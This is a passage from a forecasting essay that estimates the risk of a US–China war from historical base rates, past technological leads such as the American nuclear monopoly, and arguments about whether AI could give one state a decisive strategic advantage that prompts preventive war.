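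Not every attack counts as a war, either. Israel's raids in 1981 and 2007 ended within hours and killed very few people, far short of the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. A strike on a nuclear-armed major power would be much more likely to start a large war, which is one reason governments have avoided it.

The extra risk of a US–China war from this mechanism is the chance of a large, sudden power shift multiplied by the chance that such a shift leads to war. For illustration, a 10% chance of a shift over ten years and a 20% chance that it leads to war would add two percentage points of risk. The chance that a shift leads to war should stay low as long as both governments expect war to be very damaging, and Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a similar judgement about AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Gradual economic growth adds little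 through this mechanism, and the rates taken from past transitions already include any effect it has through rivalry or parity.

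## Checking what past technological leads did

A new technology could cause a large, sudden power shift that makes preventive war attractive. It could also tempt the state that has it to dictate terms to everyone else. Past technological leads give some idea of how often either has happened. For each lead, a forecaster needs to know its size, how long it lasted, and whether it led to war, the weaker side's submission, or neither.

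### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, the United States had a weapon that a hostile great power lacked and was trying to build. Few historical cases come closer to Fearon's model of preventive war.

Some American officers were willing to strike first. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a classified memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that American forces be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the recommendation and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

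Gentile calls all of these proposals preventive war, but some were closer to pre-emption, which means striking first when an attack is imminent. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, wrote of ordering atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States. That is a more limited proposal than attacking the Soviet Union merely because it would become stronger.

The most public calls for war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if he got the order. The air force removed him. Time's *Background For War*, published that year, reported that Truman had muffled official discussion of the subject but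 ordinary Americans kept talking about it.

The political scientist George Quester gave one reason the hawks were slow to speak up, which is that those who most feared the Soviet Union had reason to wait until America had more bombs. A poster quotes him in the online forum thread *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*.

The United States had very few atomic bombs in the first years after the war: two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In April 1947, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that none was ready for use, and a year later only about 30 aircraft could carry one. The 1946 war plan depended on forward air bases that the United States did not yet have, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a military study of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities, estimated that the attacks would destroy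 30–40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

In Fearon's model, these facts mean a modest chance of winning and heavy losses from fighting, so an attack was unattractive even though a large shift in power was coming. America also had the fewest bombs early in its monopoly, when a Soviet bomb was furthest away.

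Truman gave a different reason in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile suspects this was hindsight, because the war plans of the time were about winning a war rather than deterring one. Gentile thinks preventive war never became policy because of uncertainty about what would justify an attack and the ideal that America should not strike first. If principle held Truman back, a future president with a stronger lead might show the same restraint, but Truman's example is much less reassuring if he held back because the stockpile was small.

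### How long Americans thought they had

In 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years. The Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. One reason for the error was that the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, had given Moscow details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy.

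This mistake probably made war less likely, because a government that expects four more years of monopoly feels little pressure to use it now. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was months from catching up might attack for no reason.

### What the monopoly won

*Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the United States of these years as the undisputed world power, with Europe in ruins and the Soviet Union rebuilding. Even so, the United States could not make the Soviet government submit. The Soviet Union rejected Washington's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, which would have let the United States keep its monopoly until the whole scheme was working. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviets blockaded West Berlin that June. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could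 not carry atomic bombs. The blockade failed mainly because American and British aircraft kept the city supplied.

The American nuclear monopoly may have prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but this is hard to establish because American studies at the time expected the Soviet Union to avoid a major war for several years anyway.

The American lead also lasted longer than the monopoly. At the end of 1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design. President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it in late 1954, when the United States had far more bombs than it had under Truman in 1948. So principle, or fear of what a war would do to Europe, must explain at least part of American restraint.

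### Ships, factories and empires

The British battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. Its ten heavy guns and steam turbines made every existing battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany's first equivalent entered service in October 1909, less than three years later. Older ships now counted for less, so Germany could compete in the new class without first matching Britain's huge fleet of them.

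The result was a naval race. *This Is China's World War I Plan to Take on the Navy*, in The National Interest, summarises a Chinese article that describes an acute "naval panic" in London in 1909. Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts that year instead of four. It stayed ahead in numbers, and the race had largely ended before war came in 1914. Britain's motives are less certain. In *Are Sino-US relations really comparable to the WWI-era Anglo-German rivalry*, Epstein argues that the standard account of British naval policy cannot be right, but leaves open whether its main critics are right.

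Britain's industrial lead was much broader and lasted about a century. Around 1860 it produced roughly half of the world's iron. Britain tried to protect its lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much machinery until 1843, but people and designs left anyway. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, had built similar machines in Rhode Island by 1790. Latecomers caught up in the later nineteenth century, often using natural resources that Britain lacked, according to American Affairs. Britain fought one great power during its industrial heyday, Russia in the Crimea, but there is little evidence that its industrial lead caused that war.

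Technological leads ended in the weaker side's submission most often outside Europe. By a common estimate, Europeans and their descendants controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed at least 10,000 men and lost about 48. But the gap could be closed. Ethiopia had defeated Italy two years earlier with a large army and tens of thousands of imported rifles. Japan closed the gap most completely, defeating Russia about 50 years after American warships had forced Japan to open its ports.

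Weapons only partly explain Europe's conquests. J.C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had little military advantage over the major Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century and relied heavily on local allies. The states that Europe conquered also usually could not strike back at European cities, whereas the United States and China can each strike back at the other's.

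### Invention and adoption

Leading-sector theory, the economic part of Modelski and Thompson's theory of long cycles, is one account of how technology makes a country powerful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary, in which he credits past hegemons with "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Leading sectors are a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals.

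*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, 2024) argues instead that long-run shifts in economic power depend on how widely a country uses a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses across many industries and makes other inventions more valuable. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), the book's central claim is that broad adoption matters more than dominance of a few industries.

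Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. The first is the least decisive because Britain both led in the new industries and spread mechanisation widely, helped by its many trained mechanics and engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

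Ding stresses training that gives many ordinary engineers the skills to use a technology, from evening lectures for British mechanics to American computer science degrees. A country with brilliant inventors but few such engineers will gain less from its inventions. He judges the United States better placed than China to spread AI because it is ahead in software engineering skills and in companies' use of computing.

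Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, raise several objections to Ding's theory. Drezner agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he doubts that anyone can identify a general-purpose technology in advance and thinks the theory neglects politics. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that Ding does not specify beforehand which training institutions will work, which makes it easy to call a country's institutions effective after it has succeeded.

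David Kang argues more simply that Japan's population was too small for it to catch up with America. China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's output per head to match its economy. Ding replies that a power needs efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, a higher share than China's today. But a strong yen inflated the Japanese figure, which weakens the comparison. Kang's point about size is also hard to dismiss, though it doesn't explain why Japan's productivity did not catch up either.

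Ding's theory is about economic leadership and does not predict war. But it suggests a lower risk of war, because general-purpose technologies have taken decades to raise productivity across an economy. If AI spreads as slowly, each year's shift in power will probably be too small to motivate a preventive war.

### Why some weapons are hard to copy

Michael Horowitz makes a related argument about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He expects an innovation to spread slowly if it is expensive or if armed forces must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, while aircraft carriers require both money and a new way of fighting. Britain pioneered the carrier, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were better at using carriers in large strike forces. An old and successful military may resist such changes, so an innovation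 can help a challenger more than the leading power that invented it.

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons are more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.7 million for the F-22 stealth fighter. Each additional part can interfere with others. Solving these problems depends on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down, so stolen blueprints help less than they used to.

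Gilli and Gilli report that three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high can ruin a stealth aircraft's low visibility on radar. They also report that Soviet spies obtained information about quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were too imprecise to make them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable tools from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of export controls, so legal restrictions had evidently been part of the barrier. Robert Farley's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) makes this point more generally, adding patents and treaties as barriers and noting that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade.

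Farley also doubts that the Gillis' main comparison is fair. They contrast Germany's quick copy of the *Dreadnought* with China's slow progress on stealth fighters, but he objects that the *Dreadnought* mostly combined existing technologies. The Gillis answer in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that its turbines and fire control were new to battleships, and that the F-22 also improved on earlier aircraft. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference comes from complexity, especially since German shipyards in 1906 were probably much closer to British standards than Chinese aircraft factories in 1991 were to American ones.

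New evidence has also appeared since Gilli and Gilli wrote. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22. China has since built several hundred, and in December 2024 it flew two newer tailless designs. Outsiders can't tell whether these match American aircraft, but Gilli and Gilli were too confident if they meant that China would remain far behind for decades.

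China may not need an equal aircraft either. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains a debate over the argument, and the original article accepts that countermeasures can cancel an advantage. Near Taiwan, missiles that destroy American airfields would reduce the value of the F-22 whether or not China could build one.

### How quickly the leads closed

| Lead | Size at its height | Time before a main rival had something comparable | What followed |
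|---|---|---|---|
| British industry | About half of world iron output around 1860 | About a century | No great power submitted |
| European arms in Africa and Asia | At least 10,000 dead to 48 at Omdurman | About 50 years for Japan, too late for most others | Wars and submission |
| *Dreadnought*, 1906 | One new class of ship | Under 3 years | A naval race |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Complete monopoly | 4 years | Neither war nor submission |
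| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Complete monopoly | 3 years | Neither |
| F-22, 2005 | The only stealth fighter of its generation | About 12 years | Neither |

The leader did not attack the rival great power to preserve its advantage in any of the four cases of a lead in a single weapon. Laplace's rule puts the chance of an attack in the next such case at 17%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 49%. The four cases are also hand-picked famous examples. In 1866, Prussia had breech-loading rifles when it attacked Austria, which still used muzzle-loaders. If that case counts, the tally is one in five and Laplace's rule gives 29%, although Bismarck wanted the war for political reasons.

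Engineers used some of these technologies to build better versions of them, such as machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better computers. But rivals could buy or copy the same equipment, which kept the leader from pulling away indefinitely. The experience that Gilli and Gilli describe also builds up with each project, so it can preserve a lead, but only while the government keeps paying for new projects.

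The best historical example of a lead that kept widening is the gap between countries that industrialised and those that did not. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1800 to 6% in 1900. Foreign powers forced concessions on China throughout the second half of that period. Even this gap took decades to widen, and Japan escaped it by adopting the new technology. Leads over rivals that could adopt the technology have been much less durable, and China clearly can adopt AI. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is nevertheless a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could spread by replicating itself. No technology in the table could do the work of the people who developed it, so these cases offer little guidance about a technology that could.

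## Judging whether AI would raise the risk of a US–China war

Forecasters who can't rely on past technological leads can instead break the claim that AI would cause a preventive war into five links and judge each one:

1. AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival and keep that position.
2. The advantage comes too fast for the rival to catch up or adjust.
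3. The rival sees it coming in time to act.
4. The leading state cannot make a believable promise of restraint.
5. Attacking looks better to the rival than waiting.

The links are not independent. A sudden leap in AI, for example, would make a decisive advantage more likely and promises of restraint harder to believe.

### The case for high risk

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would speed up every later military innovation. They describe two levels of advantage it could give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat those deterrents, for example by locating submarines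 and mobile launchers. Leaders who expected a rival to gain such a monopoly might sabotage or attack its data centres first.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat could also keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage, from covert interference to physical attack, no state would dare to make one. They believe the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position. To keep this situation stable, they recommend communicating the steps of escalation clearly, building data centres far from cities, and being more open about what happens inside them. But a peace that depends on threats against the other side's homeland could break down if one government wrongly concluded that the other had made a bid for dominance.

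In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this. If both are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China would have reason to risk war to stop an American project. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't grasp the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. A rival might also gamble that it could keep an attack limited, because the United States would want to avoid a nuclear war too.

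Katzke and Futerman are arguing against racing, not making a forecast. They don't try to show that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. They say that to do so, it would have to produce a sudden leap in military power and undermine nuclear retaliation, and that rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Estimating the probability of war from their argument first requires estimating how likely those two conditions are.

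### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains preventive war, doubts the second condition. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He counts superintelligence as AGI. He argues that a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence to escape mutual nuclear vulnerability.

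A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. If the target had 100 launchers and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37%. For a 90% chance, each attack would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. Nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The target could also add decoys and move its forces at random. He mentions a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about "transparent oceans" could put missile submarines in large lakes.

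He thinks defence is even harder, because an attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably or deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile.

Fearon's argument applies to states that have arranged their forces to survive an attack. China's arsenal is less likely to survive one than Russia's because it is much smaller, so better American sensors would worry Beijing sooner than Moscow. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. He expects the threatened state to respond, but its new weapons or changes in posture could create other risks. AI could therefore make a nuclear crisis more dangerous without giving either side a decisive advantage.

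In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people wondering how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This argument is a good reason not to put the chance of such disarmament at zero, but it doesn't support any particular higher number.

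Fearon's case is also stronger against invasion or surrender than against a limited war, and a limited war would count in this forecast. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk, and the side that cares more may outbid the side with better conventional forces. This contest can include serious fighting. He also thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

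### The American lead and how fast it could grow

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into an index of AI capability. In January 2026, it reported that every model at the top of its index since 2023 had been American. The best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

Most leading Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones are closed. The lag of open models behind closed ones can be similar to the gap between the countries, but the two measurements are different because American companies also publish open models, and companies in either country can keep their best models private.

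China's disadvantage in computing power looks larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so the five-to-one ratio is rough. China also can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes, and American export rules restrict its access to the best chips.

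Two other chapters in Kreps and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a large American lead in models would last. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect rough parity and point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed well with Western ones despite export controls. Miles Brundage warns that AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government spies from stealing their work. He expects other countries to stay close behind, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to run what they build or steal.

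A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI accelerated research. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of 2,778 AI experts surveyed in 2023 thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present speed, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at today's pace, about half the time China took to field a stealth fighter after the F-22.

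This calculation assumes that everything speeds up equally. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, production processes and trained forces. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. This view is consistent with Ding's account of how slowly general-purpose technologies spread. A decisive advantage through cyberattacks would need fewer new factories than one based on drones or missile defence, so it could come faster.

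The narrow gap also lowers the risk because, by Katzke and Futerman's own reasoning, China has less reason to attack while it thinks it can win or keep up. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. The situation would be more worrying if Chinese leaders came to regard AGI as decisive just as the American lead widened.

### What leaders believe

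Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, points out in Kreps and colleagues that preventive war depends on what leaders expect, and they could be wrong. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't make a disarming strike possible, a government that fears one might still attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to make the opposite error and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which would make preventive war less likely.

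In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, they may make war more likely, but if they keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He concedes that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because bold claims attract investment.

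Leaders may also misjudge who controls the technology. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program played the board game Go at a superhuman level, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). China could therefore feel threatened by a private American project that the US government did not direct.

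Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Progress in code, data and private computing clusters is harder for outsiders to see than missiles are to count. Governments that can't tell how far a rival has got may assume the worst. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer if other countries can follow it through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Brundage disagrees about speed because he expects competitors in a hurry to neglect safety and security.

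Kreps is probably right that uncertainty causes crises, but that doesn't show that removing it would always lower the risk of war. Better information about American AI progress could prevent a war over an imaginary breakthrough. But if it revealed that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, China would have a stronger reason to attack. Uncertainty probably also made war less likely in the 1940s, when American officials overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last.

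### Whether a promise of restraint could work

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that penalties for breaking a promise may become trivial to a state with overwhelming power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to. Another is that intentions change. A president who sincerely promises restraint will leave office, and power might change that president's own aims.

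They consider both costly signals and what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling a rival very difficult or impossible. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing how the government authorises the use of force. Some of the more powerful options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They admit that it would be difficult to make a promise credible if everyone were certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

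Uncertainty makes the task easier, because the United States would only have to bring the perceived danger below the point at which a rival would attack. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30% chance that AI could give a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to trample China. The combined risk would be 6%. If attacking were sure to stop the American project but had a 10% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, China would do better to wait. If new evidence raised the chance that AI could give a decisive advantage to 90%, the combined risk would rise to 18%, and attacking would look better. Measures that halved the chance of the United States trampling China, from 40% to 20%, would then lower the combined risk to 9%, just below the 10% risk from attacking.

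Inspections could support such promises, but scholars disagree about whether they would work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so states could verify an agreement not to build one. In Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and intertwined that inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on technical standards that keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. The two pairs disagree partly because they want to inspect different things. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors can't tell from its size what its computers are doing.

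According to CNAS, Trump and Xi told their representatives in May 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI. The two governments announced an AI dialogue in September, and in November Trump named "superintelligence" as an area for cooperation. Naming a subject is a much smaller step than agreeing on limits or inspections. Like the military crisis channels, talks about AI could correct false beliefs but could not bind a much stronger state, so they justify only a small reduction in the estimated risk.

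### Whether an attack would look worthwhile

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. He contends that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that neither side would have an obvious threshold for attacking. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and greater resilience instead.

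If he is right, the threat of sabotage won't stop a race, but a preventive war is also less likely, because an attack would probably fail. In the example above, an attack with only an even chance of stopping the American project would be worthwhile only if the risk of being trampled exceeded 20%, so Chinese leaders would wait even at 18%. Hendrycks and his co-authors, by contrast, think sabotage would be relatively easy. If they are right, a state might use covert sabotage instead of open war, which would not count in this forecast unless it escalated into a war.

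In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy research China hoped to obtain. He also thinks the American AI industry is hard to cripple because it is large and varied. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the industry even more resilient, whatever course AI development takes. Spare capacity makes an attack less useful and, unlike a threat of retaliation, gives a rival little new to fear.

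Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for preventive war and conclude that its probability is low. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Katzke and Futerman mainly fear an attack by a state that is falling behind, which today would be China. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the more likely attacker is the state that gets AGI first, which would probably be the United States given its current lead. Forecasters would then need to watch the US government more closely than China's.

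Two considerations support their ranking. The state with AGI would know that the technology worked, whereas a state that was behind would have to guess at its rival's progress. The state with AGI might also expect it to help an attack succeed. But the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, and China, unlike the Soviet Union then, can already retaliate with nuclear weapons. CNAS recommends that American policymakers run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. This shows that American analysts take the possibility seriously, though it doesn't mean that the government intends to intervene.

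### Routes that don't need a decisive advantage

AI could also contribute to war without any of the five links. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. Faster military systems would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI's capabilities are also hard to measure, so both governments could believe they would win a war. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and it could arise with AI much weaker than AGI.

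They also expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, because factories on the island make a large share of the world's advanced chips. This gives the United States another reason to defend Taiwan. The factories could also discourage China from attacking, since they supply the whole world economy and a war might destroy them. But the better export rules keep the best chips from China, the less China would lose by disrupting their production. The chip industry probably raises the stakes for Washington more than it restrains Beijing, though its effect on China's decision is hard to measure.

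AI could also raise or lower the risk of fighting near Taiwan. Better targeting could tempt China to strike American bases early. Fearon guesses that AI will generally favour the defender, because attacking troops have to expose themselves as they advance. He adds that both sides might hesitate to begin a complicated operation if each feared the other had secretly penetrated its computer systems.

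### What would change the historical rate

The table gives two sets of illustrative probabilities for the next ten years. Each figure assumes that the links above it hold.

| Link | Doubtful forecaster | Worried forecaster | What would raise the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings a decisive advantage within one state's reach | 5% | 40% | AI that reliably finds submarines or mobile launchers, or disables well-defended military networks |
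| It comes too fast for the rival to adjust | 40% | 80% | AI research speeding up several-fold while the US–China gap widens |
| The rival sees it in time | 50% | 80% | Leaders citing AGI as a threat to national survival, and moving money and intelligence staff to match |
| No promise of restraint is believable | 70% | 90% | The collapse of AI talks, or official plans to use AI for permanent dominance |
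| An attack looks better than waiting and leads to war | 5% | 30% | AI facilities concentrated in a few vulnerable places, or new confidence that a war would stay limited |
| All five | 0.035% | 6.9% | |

The two forecasters' overall estimates differ by a factor of about 200, but by no more than a factor of eight on any single link. They disagree most about whether AI can provide a decisive advantage and whether an attack would look worthwhile. The evidence favours the sceptical forecaster on both questions, because nuclear forces are hard to eliminate and AI industries are hard to cripple.

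But the doubtful forecaster's total doesn't include the risk from false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one government wrongly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. With the same forecaster's figures for the last two links, this adds 0.35 percentage points to the risk of war, ten times the risk from a real advantage. So for someone who doubts that AI will be decisive, the main worry should be that leaders will believe it is.

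The risk of preventive war over AI justifies raising the ten-year forecast only slightly above the historical rate, probably by less than one percentage point in total. The routes to war through Taiwan and misjudged military strength deserve at least as much weight, because they don't require AGI. The 25-year forecast should rise by more, since there is more time for AGI to arrive and for one country to pull ahead. Verified limits on AI or a lasting balance between the two countries would justify removing most of the increase for preventive war, but not the increase for Taiwan.

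## Combining the evidence into one estimate

This section estimates the probability that a US–China war with at least 1,000 battle deaths begins within 10 or 25 years after the end of 2026. Two of the rates calculated so far lead to very different estimates. Harvard's tally, if read as 75% of rivalries going to war within 30 years, implies a risk of 4.5% a year, or 37% in a decade. The record since 1945 implies a risk of 0.84% a year for war between any two great powers. If 40% of that risk is between the United States and China, the risk of a US–China war is 0.34% a year, or 3.3% in a decade.

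The 40% is an assumption, and the second answer moves in proportion to it:

| US–China share of great-power war risk | Per year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| 40% | 0.34% | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 0.50% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.67% | 6.5% | 16% |

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, allows a rough check. In late 2025, the page for the question by havlickova.blanka (2021), *China-Russia war by 2035*, showed a 2% chance of that war, 12% for China and India, and 12% for the United States and China. It also showed a 9% chance of war between the United States and Russia before 2050, or about 3.5% by 2035 if the annual risk is constant. The US–China figure is 41% of the total of these four chances. Excluding the China–India figure, since many lists of great powers omit India, would raise that share to nearly 70%.

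### What each rate already contains

The third source, data on pairs of major powers, gives a war rate of 0.36% a year when neither power overtakes the other and 0.86% when one does. Before adjusting any of the three rates, a forecaster has to check which factors it already accounts for.

| Factor | Harvard's tally | Post-1945 rate × 40% | Pairs of major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry and shifting power | Included | Included through the 40% share | Shifting power only, in the overtaking rate |
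| Nuclear weapons | Almost absent | Included | Partly: about 30% of the observations are from after 1947 |
| Whether China has peaked | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| AI | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Counting the same factor twice can make the estimate far too high or far too low. Multiplying Harvard's 4.5% annual rate by 2.4 for an overtaking would give 10.8% a year, or 68% in a decade, but the Harvard rate already includes the effect of a power shift. Cutting the post-1945 rate to a fifth because of nuclear weapons would give 0.7% in a decade, but that rate already includes their effect, since they existed throughout the period.

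### The worked estimate

Harvard's rate of 4.5% a year needs to be much lower to account for nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed great powers have been hostile to each other for roughly 100 years in total without a war, and the chance of that at Harvard's rate is 1%. Suppose four possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand: nuclear weapons leave the rate unchanged, halve it, cut it to a fifth or cut it to a tenth. The chances of 100 years without a war are then 1%, 10%, 41% and 64%. Updating on the record gives the four possibilities weights of 1%, 9%, 35% and 55%, and the weighted average rate is about 0.8% a year.

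For the pair data, the estimate uses 0.61%, midway between the two rates, because China has overtaken the United States on some measures of national strength but not others. This figure is biased downward because most major-power pairs are not rivals, and upward because most of the observations predate nuclear weapons. The two biases may not cancel, but there is no good basis for correcting only one.

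Each of the three rates has a serious weakness, so weighting them equally is reasonable. The Harvard rate needed the biggest correction and comes from a list that probably over-represents wars. The post-1945 rate comes from the right era but depends on a guessed share. The pair data include peaceful pairs, but few that resemble the United States and China.

| Step | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
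|---|---|---|
| Harvard's rate, cut for nuclear weapons (0.8% a year) | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| Post-1945 rate × 40% (0.34% a year) | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| Pairs of major powers (0.61% a year) | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| Average of the three | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Adjusted for China's possible paths | 5.5% | 12% |
| Plus AI | 7% | 16% |

The adjustment for China's path uses the earlier weights of 40% for a continuing rise, 30% for a peak and 30% for lasting decline. Compared with a constant risk, this mixture lowers the 10-year figure by about 3% of its value and the 25-year figure by about 12%. The additions for AI, which are based on judgement rather than measurement, are 1.5 percentage points over ten years and four points over 25 years. The ten-year addition consists of half a point for preventive war over AGI and one point for a more dangerous Taiwan dispute and misjudged military strength.

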